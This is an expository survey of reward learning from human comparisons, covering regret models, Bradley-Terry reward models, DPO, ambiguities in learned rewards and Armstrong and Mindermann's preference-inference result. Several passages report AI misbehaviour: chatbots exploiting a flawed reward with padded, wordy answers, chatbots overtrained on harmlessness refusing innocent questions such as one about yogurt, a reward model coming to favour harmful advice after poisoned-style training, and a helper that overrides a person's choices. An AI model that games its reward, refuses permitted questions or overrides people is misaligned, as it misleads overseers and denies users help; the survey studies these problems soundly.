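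Comparisons that form a chain can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose a judge prefers X to Y 73% of the time, Y to Z 73% of the time, and X to Z 88% of the time. If the same noise curve applies to every pair, the difference between X and Y equals the difference between Y and Z, and the difference between X and Z is their sum. So 88% must represent twice the difference that 73% does, whatever the shape of the curve. With enough chains, the observer can reconstruct the whole curve except for its scale.

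*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) gives conditions under which this works for comparisons of AI answers. There must be at least three answers to a prompt, and the comparisons must be varied enough that any difference within the model's range can be extended by any small amount. The comparisons then determine the reward up to a common scale and a separate constant for each prompt. Kallus fixes how far the trained model may move from a reference model, and within that limit doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same, so the scale does not matter for the intended use. The result still depends on the assumption that noise varies only with the difference in reward, which would fail if judges were more careful with medical questions than with jokes.

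### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

These results also assume that people compare returns, meaning sums of reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. If an agent loses 1 at each step until it reaches a goal, a recording of two steps towards the goal and a recording of two steps away both have a return of −2. A judge who compares returns would have no preference, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the recording of steps towards the goal.

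They propose that people compare regret, which measures how far each step falls short of the best available one:

regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)].

V* is the value of a state if the agent acts optimally from then on, and Q* is the value of first taking the given action and then acting optimally. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. Each step away reduces the total reward by 1 and takes another step to undo, so the second recording has a regret of 4.

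According to Knox and colleagues, unlimited comparisons of equal-length segments determine which policies are best if people judge the segments by regret. This holds with or without noise, because the segments with the lowest regret are exactly those in which every action is optimal. The comparisons may not be enough if people judge by the sum of rewards.

In one counterexample, an agent can take a safe option with a reward of 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should choose the safe option. In both cases, a noiseless judge who compares sums of reward ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, so the ranking cannot be used to tell which action is better. A judge who compares regret ranks both outcomes of the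 gamble above the safe option when the prize is 11, and below it when the prize is 9.

Logistic noise would in principle solve this problem for sums of reward. But with β = 1, the judge would wrongly prefer safety to winning in about one in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11 and one in 8,100 if it were 9, and nobody collects enough answers to one question to measure such rates.

Even noisy comparisons can also fail to identify the objective if all segments have the same length. Adding a constant to every reward then changes both sums in a comparison equally, so the judgements stay the same. But the best policy can change. Adding 2 to each reward would turn the agent's loss of 1 per step into a gain of 1, making it best never to reach the goal. In the analysis by Skalse and colleagues, noisy comparisons of fragments avoid this ambiguity because the fragments differ in length.

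Skalse and colleagues show that potential shaping leaves V* − Q* unchanged, so judgements based on regret can never reveal it. The traveller who likes reaching A and the one who likes leaving it both have a regret of 0 for going to A and 0.9 for going to B. An analyst who mistook these judgements for sums of reward would infer a penalty of 0.9 for going to B and no other rewards. That reward leads to the right trip today but could lead to the wrong one if the road out of A closed.

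### Experiments with human judges

To test the two models on people, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid and taught its rewards to subjects as dollar amounts. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road surface, coins and roadblocks. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

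The researchers knew the rewards, so they could calculate how well each model predicted the subjects' answers. On held-out data, the average loss (lower is better) was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the sum of rewards and 0.57 for regret, which corresponds to giving the actual answers a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Even regret left most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, subjects tended to prefer the segment that ended in a more promising position relative to its start, which the sum of rewards cannot explain.

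The regret model and the sum-of-rewards model both produced nearly optimal policies when they learned from at least about 180 preferences. With between 18 and 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often. If anything, the comparison favoured the sum-of-rewards model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences specifically to help it.

Every move in the game had a certain outcome, so the experiment could not show whether people judge decisions or their results. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a poor decision with a good result. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues therefore separate two measures in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). One is regret, and the other is the change in expected return, which is the sum of rewards plus the value of the final state minus the value of the first. The two agree when outcomes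 are certain. When outcomes are uncertain, a lucky course of action scores higher on the change in expected return. In the example of the risky prize, a noiseless judge who used this measure would rank winning above safety and safety above losing for both prizes, so the observer again could not tell which action was better.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried to make people's judgements fit a chosen model. When they displayed each segment's sum of rewards or regret, the subjects' answers moved towards the displayed measure, though nobody had told them to use it. Training people to calculate one of the measures had a similar effect in groups of ten. Subjects trained to calculate the sum of rewards followed that model more closely, but the rewards learned from their answers led to comparatively poor policies.

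In practice, trainers would have to teach the method in one task and use it in another whose reward they don't know. When the researchers switched subjects from the delivery game to a spaceship game, the training in sums of reward carried over but the training in regret did not. They suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and subjects in that group reported more trouble concentrating. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings.

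### Asking how much better

Another option is to ask people directly how strong their preferences are. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no training method can always find the most preferred AI model from answers to "which is better?" alone. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical mistake and another improves the style of two harmless answers. Two developers may agree on which answer is better for each prompt but prefer different models because they disagree about how much each prompt matters. Their data would be identical, so any method would choose the same model for both, and one of them would get the model they like less.

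The theorem concerns data without choice frequencies, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that frequencies would not help much. Almost everyone prefers a correctly spelled answer to one with an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100%, so the logistic formula assigns both improvements equal importance. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair.

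In one study, five labellers said how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, instead of only choosing the better one. They made more than 25,000 such judgements. If money measures value, these payments determine the reward up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. The labellers reported that naming an amount took 6 to 10% longer than choosing.

In a small test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%, with ties counted as correct for both.

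After full training runs, models trained with and without payments chose the preferred answer about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. Weighting each case by its payment widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%, though this measure naturally favours training on payments. When another AI model rated the importance of each case, the gap was three percentage points. Training on payments did worse on matters of style. The labellers never actually paid. The method also treats an improvement worth five dollars as exactly five times as valuable as one worth one dollar.

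A less demanding approach is to rank the differences without assigning numbers to them. The judge with returns of 0, 1 and 1.5 and the judge with returns of 0, 1 and 10 rank the trajectories in the same order, but only the first considers the step from worst to middle larger than the step from middle to best. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of differences can determine utility up to its scale and zero point.

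One method ranks comparisons by an indicator of preference strength, such as how quickly a person answered, and trains a reward model to reproduce both the choices and the ranking. It can rank comparisons within separate groups, such as each person's answers, because a slow answer for one person may be fast for another. The indicator therefore only needs to rank preference strengths correctly within each group.

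Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signs of preference strength on a dataset of paired AI answers, with each pair judged by four people. They evaluated the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate test of how well such models pick the better answer.

| Sign of strength | Result compared with choices alone |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four people | 3.0 percentage points better |
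| Whether the person called the preference slight or clear | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| Response time | Performed poorly |

Training that used agreement also matched the final score of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several judgements per pair, and agreement can be low because people want different things, even when each person's preference is strong. Response times may have failed because people also had to fill in categories and justifications, which took time unrelated to the strength of their preferences.

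A reward model with a higher test score ranks answers better, but it may still get the sizes of the differences between them wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues could check these sizes directly only in simulations, where they knew the true utilities. In those simulations, their method recovered the differences better than training on choices alone, and its advantage was smallest when the simulated response times were noisiest.

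## Reward models for language models: what answer comparisons determine

Chatbot developers collect comparisons of answers mainly to train reward models, whose scores then guide the chatbot's training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a collection of judgements by 1,500 people in 75 countries. One participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions can change. The participant preferred the second answer, which was more accurate and also much longer.

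### From answer pairs to scores

Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer and a rejected one. To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and answer into a list of features φ(x,y). In the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA there are 4,096 of them. The new layer computes the score as a weighted sum:

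r(x,y) = w₁φ₁(x,y) + w₂φ₂(x,y) + …

The probability P that a person prefers one answer to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula used for trajectories, with scores in place of returns and β = 1.

Training adjusts the weights, and usually the rest of the network too, to minimise the average of −log P over the choices people made. If the preferred answer scores 2 points more than the rejected one, P is 88% and −log P is 0.13. If the person had chosen the other answer, −log P would be 2.13. With the features held fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

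Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what training a reward model on pairwise comparisons yields with unlimited data. If the model can represent a score that fits people's choice frequencies, training recovers those frequencies for the pairs that people compared. If it can't, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The guarantee does not cover pairs that nobody compared.

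### A free constant for every prompt

The formula for P depends only on the difference between two answers' scores for the same prompt. Adding any amount c(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x therefore changes no predictions, and this amount can differ from prompt to prompt. If people have compared enough answers to each prompt, these shifts are the only ambiguity left in the scores.

It has no effect on the usual next step, in which developers train the chatbot to score highly without straying far from a reference model, normally the chatbot as it was before this training. The chatbot's policy π maximises

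E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the chatbot's answers. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the policy stays the same. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and β = 1, scores of 2 and 0 lead to probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 7 and 5.

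As long as the chatbot has no influence over which prompts it receives, the constants add the same amount to every policy's objective, so they don't change how any two policies compare, even if training never reaches the best one. In a long conversation, though, the chatbot's answers affect what the user asks next. If developers trained it on the sum of its scores over the conversation, and the reward model happened to add 5 points to every answer about cooking, the chatbot could raise its total score by steering people towards recipes.

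Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this ambiguity. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same policy. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. Developers can therefore replace the score with β log(π/π_ref) and fit the chatbot to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every equivalence class contains a reward of this form, the one for which Z(x) = 1. In the example with scores of 2 and 0, its values are 0.57 and −1.43.

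The constants do matter to anyone who compares scores across prompts. Suppose a reward model gives 7 to an answer about bread and 3 to an answer about chest pain. If 5 is subtracted from every score for the bread prompt, the scores fit the comparisons equally well, but the bread answer now gets 2 and ranks below the chest pain answer. A developer who keeps all answers that score above 5 for training would be choosing prompts partly by their arbitrary constants. Comparing two chatbots by their average scores is safe if both answered the same prompts, because the constants then cancel.

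### Features that always vary together

The ambiguity is more serious if the training pairs never vary in some direction. Suppose a reward model has only two features, accuracy and length, and in every training pair one answer scores 1 higher than the other on both, roughly as in the example from PRISM. People choose that answer 88% of the time, so the two weights must add up to 2. The last two columns give the predictions of three such reward models.

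| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | More accurate answer is longer | More accurate answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

In the third column, the feature difference is (1, 1), and the score gap is 2 for all three models. In the fourth, the difference is (1, −1), and the gaps are 2, 0 and −2. Weights of 1 + t and 1 − t fit the training pairs for any t, so the prediction for a short, accurate answer could be anything between 0 and 100%. Adding more pairs of the same kind would not narrow this range, and testing the model on held-out pairs of that kind would not reveal the problem.

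The details of training determine which of these models a developer gets. Gradient descent changes the two weights equally here, because the features differ equally in every pair. Starting from (0, 0), it reaches (1, 1), which gives the more accurate answer a 50% chance of being preferred when it is shorter. Starting from (0.5, −0.5), it reaches (1.5, 0.5), which raises that chance to 73%. The unit of length also affects the result. If the developer halves it, so that answers differ by 1 in accuracy and 2 in length, gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches (0.4, 0.8), and the predicted chance for the shorter, more accurate answer is 23% instead of 50%.

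Liu and colleagues state the general rule for weighted sums of features: comparisons identify the weights only in directions that affect differences in score. Pukdee and colleagues measure how close a dataset comes to leaving a direction unidentified. Their measure, connectivity, is the least that two reward models can disagree on the training pairs if they disagree by a given amount on the answers of interest. For weighted sums, it reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. Suppose the features are accuracy and length, and they differ by (1, 1) in every pair. The eigenvalues are then 2 and 0, and the 0 corresponds to raising one weight while lowering the other by the same amount. If the more accurate answer is shorter in 10% of pairs, the eigenvalues become 1.8 and 0.2. Both weights are then identifiable, but their difference is still harder to estimate than their sum.

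### Unconnected answers and answers outside the data

Comparisons also don't determine the difference in score between groups of answers that nobody compared with each other. Suppose a prompt asks for a short program, and labellers compare two Python answers with each other and two Java answers with each other. In each language, the better answer wins 88% of the time. Scores of 2 and 0 in both languages fit these results, but so do scores of 2 and 0 for Python and 12 and 10 for Java.

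Adding a different constant to each group's scores changes how the chatbot answers, because the chatbot chooses between the groups. If the reference model gives all four answers equally often and β = 1, the chatbot gives the better Python answer 44% of the time with the first set of scores. With the second set, it gives that answer 0.004% of the time and the worse Java answer 12% of the time.

The 2026 review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* covers fixed lists of items, such as sports teams. It defines identifiability relative to the comparison graph, in which a line joins every two items that have been compared. Kaufmann and colleagues apply the classical results to reward models and conclude that there is no basis for comparing utilities across domains if the training pairs never cross domains. With limited data, comparisons between two groups of items aren't enough to determine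 the gap between their scores. Each group must also win at least once, because if one won every comparison, the fit would keep improving as the estimated gap grew.

Common ways of choosing pairs can weaken the connections between answers. A developer may generate N answers to a prompt and pair the best with another. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that as N grows, the graph approaches a star, with every line leading to the best answer. If the developer pairs the best with the worst, the graph approaches a single line between those two. Such pairs have large, easily learned gaps but contain little information about the answers in between.

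Pukdee and colleagues tested whether connectivity matters in real data. They fitted output layers to a frozen Llama-3.1-8B with 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then tested the layers on the same general-purpose questions from UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the test labels.

| Training data | Margin between answers | Connectivity to the test questions (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
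|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Reward models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which consist largely of comparisons about safety, did worse on general questions than one trained on SHP, despite larger margins. UltraFeedback gave the best result even though it has less connectivity than SHP, so connectivity does not fully explain the differences. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just four datasets and one of them was matched to the test.

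When an answer is unlike any in the data, its score depends on how the network generalises. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs of sound and harmful advice on subjects such as medicine, law and sport, with the harmful answer marked as preferred. The models also came to prefer harmful answers to open-ended general questions outside those subjects, while training on harmless control pairs had no such effect. The labels were equally consistent with preferring harmful advice only on the subjects in the data.

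Direct preference optimisation also has this ambiguity. If people compare only two of three possible answers, a perfect fit determines the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but not how often the chatbot gives the third.

### Disagreement among reward models with the same training data

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, looked for such differences directly. They trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, on about 50,000 pairs from eight public collections. They then froze the network, added nine more output layers and trained all ten on the same pairs. Each layer had 2,048 weights.

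In each of four benchmark sets, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred answer averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. Arbitrary constants in the scores could account for all of this variance. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also computed the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores for each pair. They report that the variance of these differences was also "substantial", but give no figure. Constants cancel in the differences, so the ten scorers also differed in ways that affect their predictions.

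It is less clear how much of this disagreement comes from ambiguity in the data. Ten scorers that ranked all answers identically but used different scales would also have different gaps, and Banerjee and colleagues did not check for this. They also trained the ten layers for only half a pass through the data. With the network frozen, the layers would eventually have reached the same predictions on the training pairs, so stopping early may explain part of the disagreement. But sharing a network probably hid some ambiguity, because ten separately trained networks could also have differed in their features.

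*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which presents a method for balancing goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, reports a more concrete disagreement. Chatbots trained with a strong emphasis on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while another harmlessness model, held back for testing, penalised them. The two models may have been trained on different data, so this is weaker evidence of ambiguity than a disagreement between models fitted to the same pairs. Still, it shows that a harmlessness score can reward refusal itself, which often goes together with harmlessness when the question is dangerous.

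### High accuracy and a bad policy

A reward model can be almost perfect on held-out pairs and still lead to a worse chatbot. Suppose people care only about accuracy, so the true weights are (2, 0), but training arrived at (0, 2). The reference model gives three kinds of answers:

- Short and wrong, with features (0, 0), in 50% of cases
- Long and accurate, with features (1, 1), in 49.9%
- Padded nonsense, which is wrong and very long, with features (0, 5), in 0.1%

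If a tester draws pairs of answers from the reference model, 99.8% of the pairs contain no padded nonsense, and the learned score predicts people's choices on those pairs exactly. But it gives padded nonsense 10 points, when the true reward is 0.

| Policy | Short and wrong | Long and accurate | Padded nonsense | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
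| Trained on the true reward, β = 1 | 12% | 88% | 0.02% | 1.76 |
| Trained on the learned score, β = 1 | 2% | 14% | 84% | 0.28 |
| Trained on the learned score, β = 2 | 25% | 68% | 7% | 1.35 |

Training multiplies the odds of padded nonsense over short wrong answers by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A heavier penalty for diverging from the reference model limits the damage, and in this example the chatbot still improves on the reference model at β = 2. But nobody could have chosen that value from the held-out accuracy, which is the same in both rows.

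Liu and colleagues similarly explain that held-out pairs measure the average error on the answers people compared, but after training the error that matters is on the answers the new policy gives. Optimisation makes those answers more common precisely when the score overrates them. The results are typically repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that people judge to be poor.

Developers run the same risk if they leave the chatbot unchanged, generate N answers each time and show the user the highest-scoring one. With 16 answers, the user sees the padded nonsense 1.6% of the time, and with 1,000 they see it 63% of the time. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that both methods can eventually lower quality, as measured by a stronger reward model.

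Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that a reward model's ranking accuracy often correlates poorly with how well a chatbot performs after training on it. Some misrankings are harmless, and some even help training. The paper proposes measures that weight each error by the harm it would do. These usually predicted performance better than accuracy did across three families of language models, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

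### Which remedies remove which ambiguity

| Remedy | Constant for each prompt | Features that vary together | Unconnected groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed comparison pairs | Remains | Removed, if the pairs separate the features | Removed, if the pairs link the groups |
| Absolute anchors | Removed | Remains, unless the anchored answers separate the features | Removed |
| Ensembles | Remains | Detected, if the members differ | Detected, if the members differ |
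| Causal features | Remains | Removed only by an added assumption | Remains |

The most direct remedy is to design the pairs that are compared. In the example with accuracy and length, 100 labels on pairs where the more accurate answer is shorter would give an estimate of the difference between the two weights with a standard error of about 0.2, if the true weights are equal. In the general formula given by Liu and colleagues, the information that a comparison provides about the weights is proportional to P(1 − P) and to the square of the feature difference in the relevant direction. Pairs in which one answer is almost certain to be preferred therefore add little information.

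*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of which answers to compare. For each prompt, 30 language models write answers, an ensemble of small networks estimates each answer's score and how uncertain that score is, and an algorithm picks two answers for an AI judge to compare. The most successful algorithms favoured pairs that might have a large gap in quality. With as little as one-sixth of the labels, their data gave results at least as good as those from fixed selection rules.

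This success was in the trained models' benchmark performance, which is a different aim from removing ambiguity. A reward model that can't yet separate accuracy from length predicts the largest reward gap between a long accurate answer and a short wrong one, but labelling that pair wouldn't show how accuracy trades off against length. An algorithm that looks for the most uncertain comparison would be more likely to choose a pair that does. Melikidze and colleagues also tested such an algorithm, but their own did better on average.

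Even well-chosen pairs help only if the Bradley-Terry model describes how the labellers choose. Some labellers may instead skim the answers and pick the longer one by default. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if attention and defaults can vary freely from pair to pair, any reward can fit the labels, and neither more labels nor a larger network will change that.

Absolute anchors are judgements of single answers, such as whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use them for reward models that predict both an average reward r and a spread s, which reflects how much people's opinions vary. Under their model, the probability of preferring one answer to another is

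Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a constant to r changes nothing, and neither does multiplying r and s by the same number, so comparisons leave even the scale open.

If people's rewards for an answer are normally distributed, two thresholds are enough to determine the mean r and standard deviation s. Suppose "acceptable" means a reward above 0 and "good" means a reward above 1. If 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, then r = 1 and s = 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, then r is still 1 but s is 2. Because the thresholds are the same for every prompt, scores are comparable across prompts and between groups of answers, provided that judges apply the same standard to a question about bread as to one about chest pain.

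Fang and colleagues prove this only for the kinds of answers in the data. If every anchored answer is either long and accurate or short and wrong, anchors give as little information about short accurate answers as comparisons did. In their experiments, the anchor labels came from existing reward models and AI judges. The method improved results on four datasets with divided opinions, but such anchors pass on the labelling model's mistakes.

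An ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same data, can reveal an ambiguity without resolving it. Models with the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the long accurate answer 2 points, but they give the padded nonsense 0, 5 and 10. Liu and colleagues describe a cautious score that subtracts a multiple of the spread in the models' scores from their average. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 2 points for the accurate answer and 5 − 5 = 0 for the nonsense, which are the true rewards. If people had wanted length, the same subtraction would have penalised the answers they liked best. If all three models had started with a bias towards length, they would have given the same wrong score.

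Banerjee and colleagues used their ten scorers in a related way, penalising changes to the chatbot more heavily where the scores varied more. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, with this penalty and 80 with the standard one. The share that ended up worse than the original was 5% with their penalty and 29% with the standard one, with no significant difference in average quality, as judged by a larger reward model. But their penalty uses the variance of the raw scores, so it treats disagreement about a prompt's arbitrary constant as disagreement about its answers. Using differences in score between answers to the same prompt would avoid this.

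Causal features are meant to keep irrelevant properties out of the score. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the network's features into two parts and compute the score from only one. A second output layer is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, while the features are trained to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must still contain enough information to reconstruct the original features, so properties that do not help to predict choices should end up in the part not used for the score. Yang and colleagues report that their reward models are more accurate on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitive to length and flattery.

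The method can work only if the data distinguish the relevant property from the irrelevant one. When accuracy and length always vary together, length predicts people's choices as well as accuracy does, so training removes length from the ignored part. Some of the earlier methods that Yang and colleagues review require the developer to name length as an unwanted feature, which resolves the ambiguity through the developer's assumption rather than the data.

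If such an assumption is wrong, the learned reward can be wrong too. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a reward model must give the same score to any two answers that its features don't distinguish. They found that an intermediate number of features was often best, because finer distinctions can also expose disagreements among labellers that no single score fits. In the example, removing length leaves (2, 0) as the only solution, and it would fit every training pair just as well if people had been choosing the longer answer.

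## Unknown rationality: separating what people want from how they choose

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the behavioural model, but nobody knows it for real people. Suppose Clara plays chess against a friend every week and always loses. She might be trying to win but playing badly, or she might want her friend to win and be choosing her moves well to that end. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that an observer who has to infer both the reward and the behavioural model cannot rule out any reward, even with complete knowledge of someone's behaviour.

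### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann call the behavioural model a planner, p. It takes a reward R and returns a policy, and it contains all of a person's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) explains the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows both π and the environment exactly, so watching for longer would add no information.

For any policy π and any reward, some planner turns that reward into π. One example is the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives.

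Clara's friend often offers her a pawn, and she usually takes it and loses her queen two moves later. The table gives five explanations that fit every move she makes.

| What Clara wants | How she turns this into moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Looks one move ahead and captures what she can |
| Nothing | Plays these moves whatever she wants |
| To play exactly the moves she plays | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward |
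| To avoid exactly the moves she plays | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward |
| To lose | Looks one move ahead, but plays for the opposite of what she wants |

Most people would pick the explanation in which Clara wants to win. Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three degenerate. One sets the reward to zero everywhere. The other two set it to 1 or to −1 for each move she makes, and to 0 for all other moves. The last row reverses both the planner and the reward of the first. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) and the two reversals cancel.

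Observing the agent in more environments removed much of the ambiguity that Amin and Singh studied, because their agent always chose the best action. When the agent's rationality is unknown, more environments still rule out some explanations. If Clara also takes pawns that are safe to take, she is probably not a strong player trying to lose. But all five explanations in the table also predict that she takes those pawns, since each covers her moves in every position. One can treat any collection of environments as one large environment with separate regions, so the theorem still applies.

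This matters to anyone who wants to help. The regret of a policy is the return it gives up compared with the best policy for the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, for every policy π, some reward R gives

regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × the largest regret of any policy under any reward.

Suppose a coach can either help Clara win or help her lose, and each outcome is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The largest possible regret is 2. A coach who tosses a coin limits it to 1, and no other rule does better.

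### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations for the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex an explanation is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs its planner and reward.

Any explanation is enough to reproduce the behaviour, by running its planner on its reward. Suppose the shortest program for all of Clara's moves is a million bits long, and the instruction to apply a planner to a reward takes 100 bits. No explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding that instruction would give a program for the moves shorter than a million bits. A program for "wants nothing and plays these moves anyway" needs the million bits for the moves and perhaps 100 more, so it is within 200 bits of the shortest possible explanation. The other two degenerate explanations are similarly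 short.

Reversing an explanation adds even less length, almost none. In a program where Clara wants to win, it only requires replacing "win" with "lose" in the reward and "highest" with "lowest" in the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify every bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also need information that is not in the behaviour, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may judge differently when the questions come in another order. This conjecture is the weakest premise, because nobody has written out the intended explanation, so its length can't be measured. But the reversed explanation is a problem without that premise too. Even if the simplest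 explanation included "wants to win", another that included "wants to lose" would be almost as simple.

Complexity also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the intended explanation is the single symbol "0". Changing the language changes the length of the shortest program for an explanation by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which applying a planner or changing a sign takes little code. Someone who chose a language because it favours the intended explanation would already have to know that explanation.

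Physicists explain the history of the world by laws and initial conditions, but one could also write down a law that produces the same history whatever the initial conditions. One might therefore object that the argument proves too much, since it would apply to physics as well. The ambiguity matters little in physics because both versions predict the same events. It matters to a coach because explanations that predict the same actions from Clara have different implications for how to help her.

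Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. If running time counts as well as length, the explanation in which Clara wants nothing still scores well, because it takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex also fails, because a mixture of degenerate explanations, each covering some of the positions, would qualify.

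### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

The theorem allows every conceivable planner, but real observers always rule some out. If Clara tells an observer that she wants to win, her answer is evidence of what she wants only under the assumption that people usually describe their wishes truthfully. Her answers are part of her behaviour, so a planner that makes her play for the opposite of what she wants can also make her say the opposite.

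Looking inside her head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who plays poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one other hand could beat. Bob is behaving very confidently. Alice calls his bet, and either of two procedures could have led her to do so:

- She estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, because she wants the money.
- She estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls if it is below half, because she wants to flatter him by losing.

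Anyone who could read the procedure would know which it was, if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is the chance of winning. Brains have no such labels, so a psychologist would need further assumptions to decide what a pattern of activity represents.

People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Their theorem does not rule out such assumptions, and they hope a few weak ones would be enough to infer the rest from data.

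For Clara, it would be enough to assume that she cares only about the result of the game, and that she gets the result she wants whenever this takes one obvious move. Then, if she always plays checkmate when it is one move away, she must want to win, and giving up her queen for a pawn is a mistake. Either assumption could be wrong, though. If Clara just enjoys capturing pieces, for example, taking the pawn is not a mistake.

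Even the correct explanation of a person's behaviour may not be a safe guide to action. If Clara wins 10% of her games alone and 90% when a coach dictates her moves through an earpiece, a coach who maximises her wins will always dictate. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a helper who maximises an irrational person's reward can generally achieve more of it by overriding that person's choices. They acknowledge that their formalism does not represent self-determination.

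### Knowing everything a person would do

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it assumes away limits on data and computation, but he considers it far from solved.

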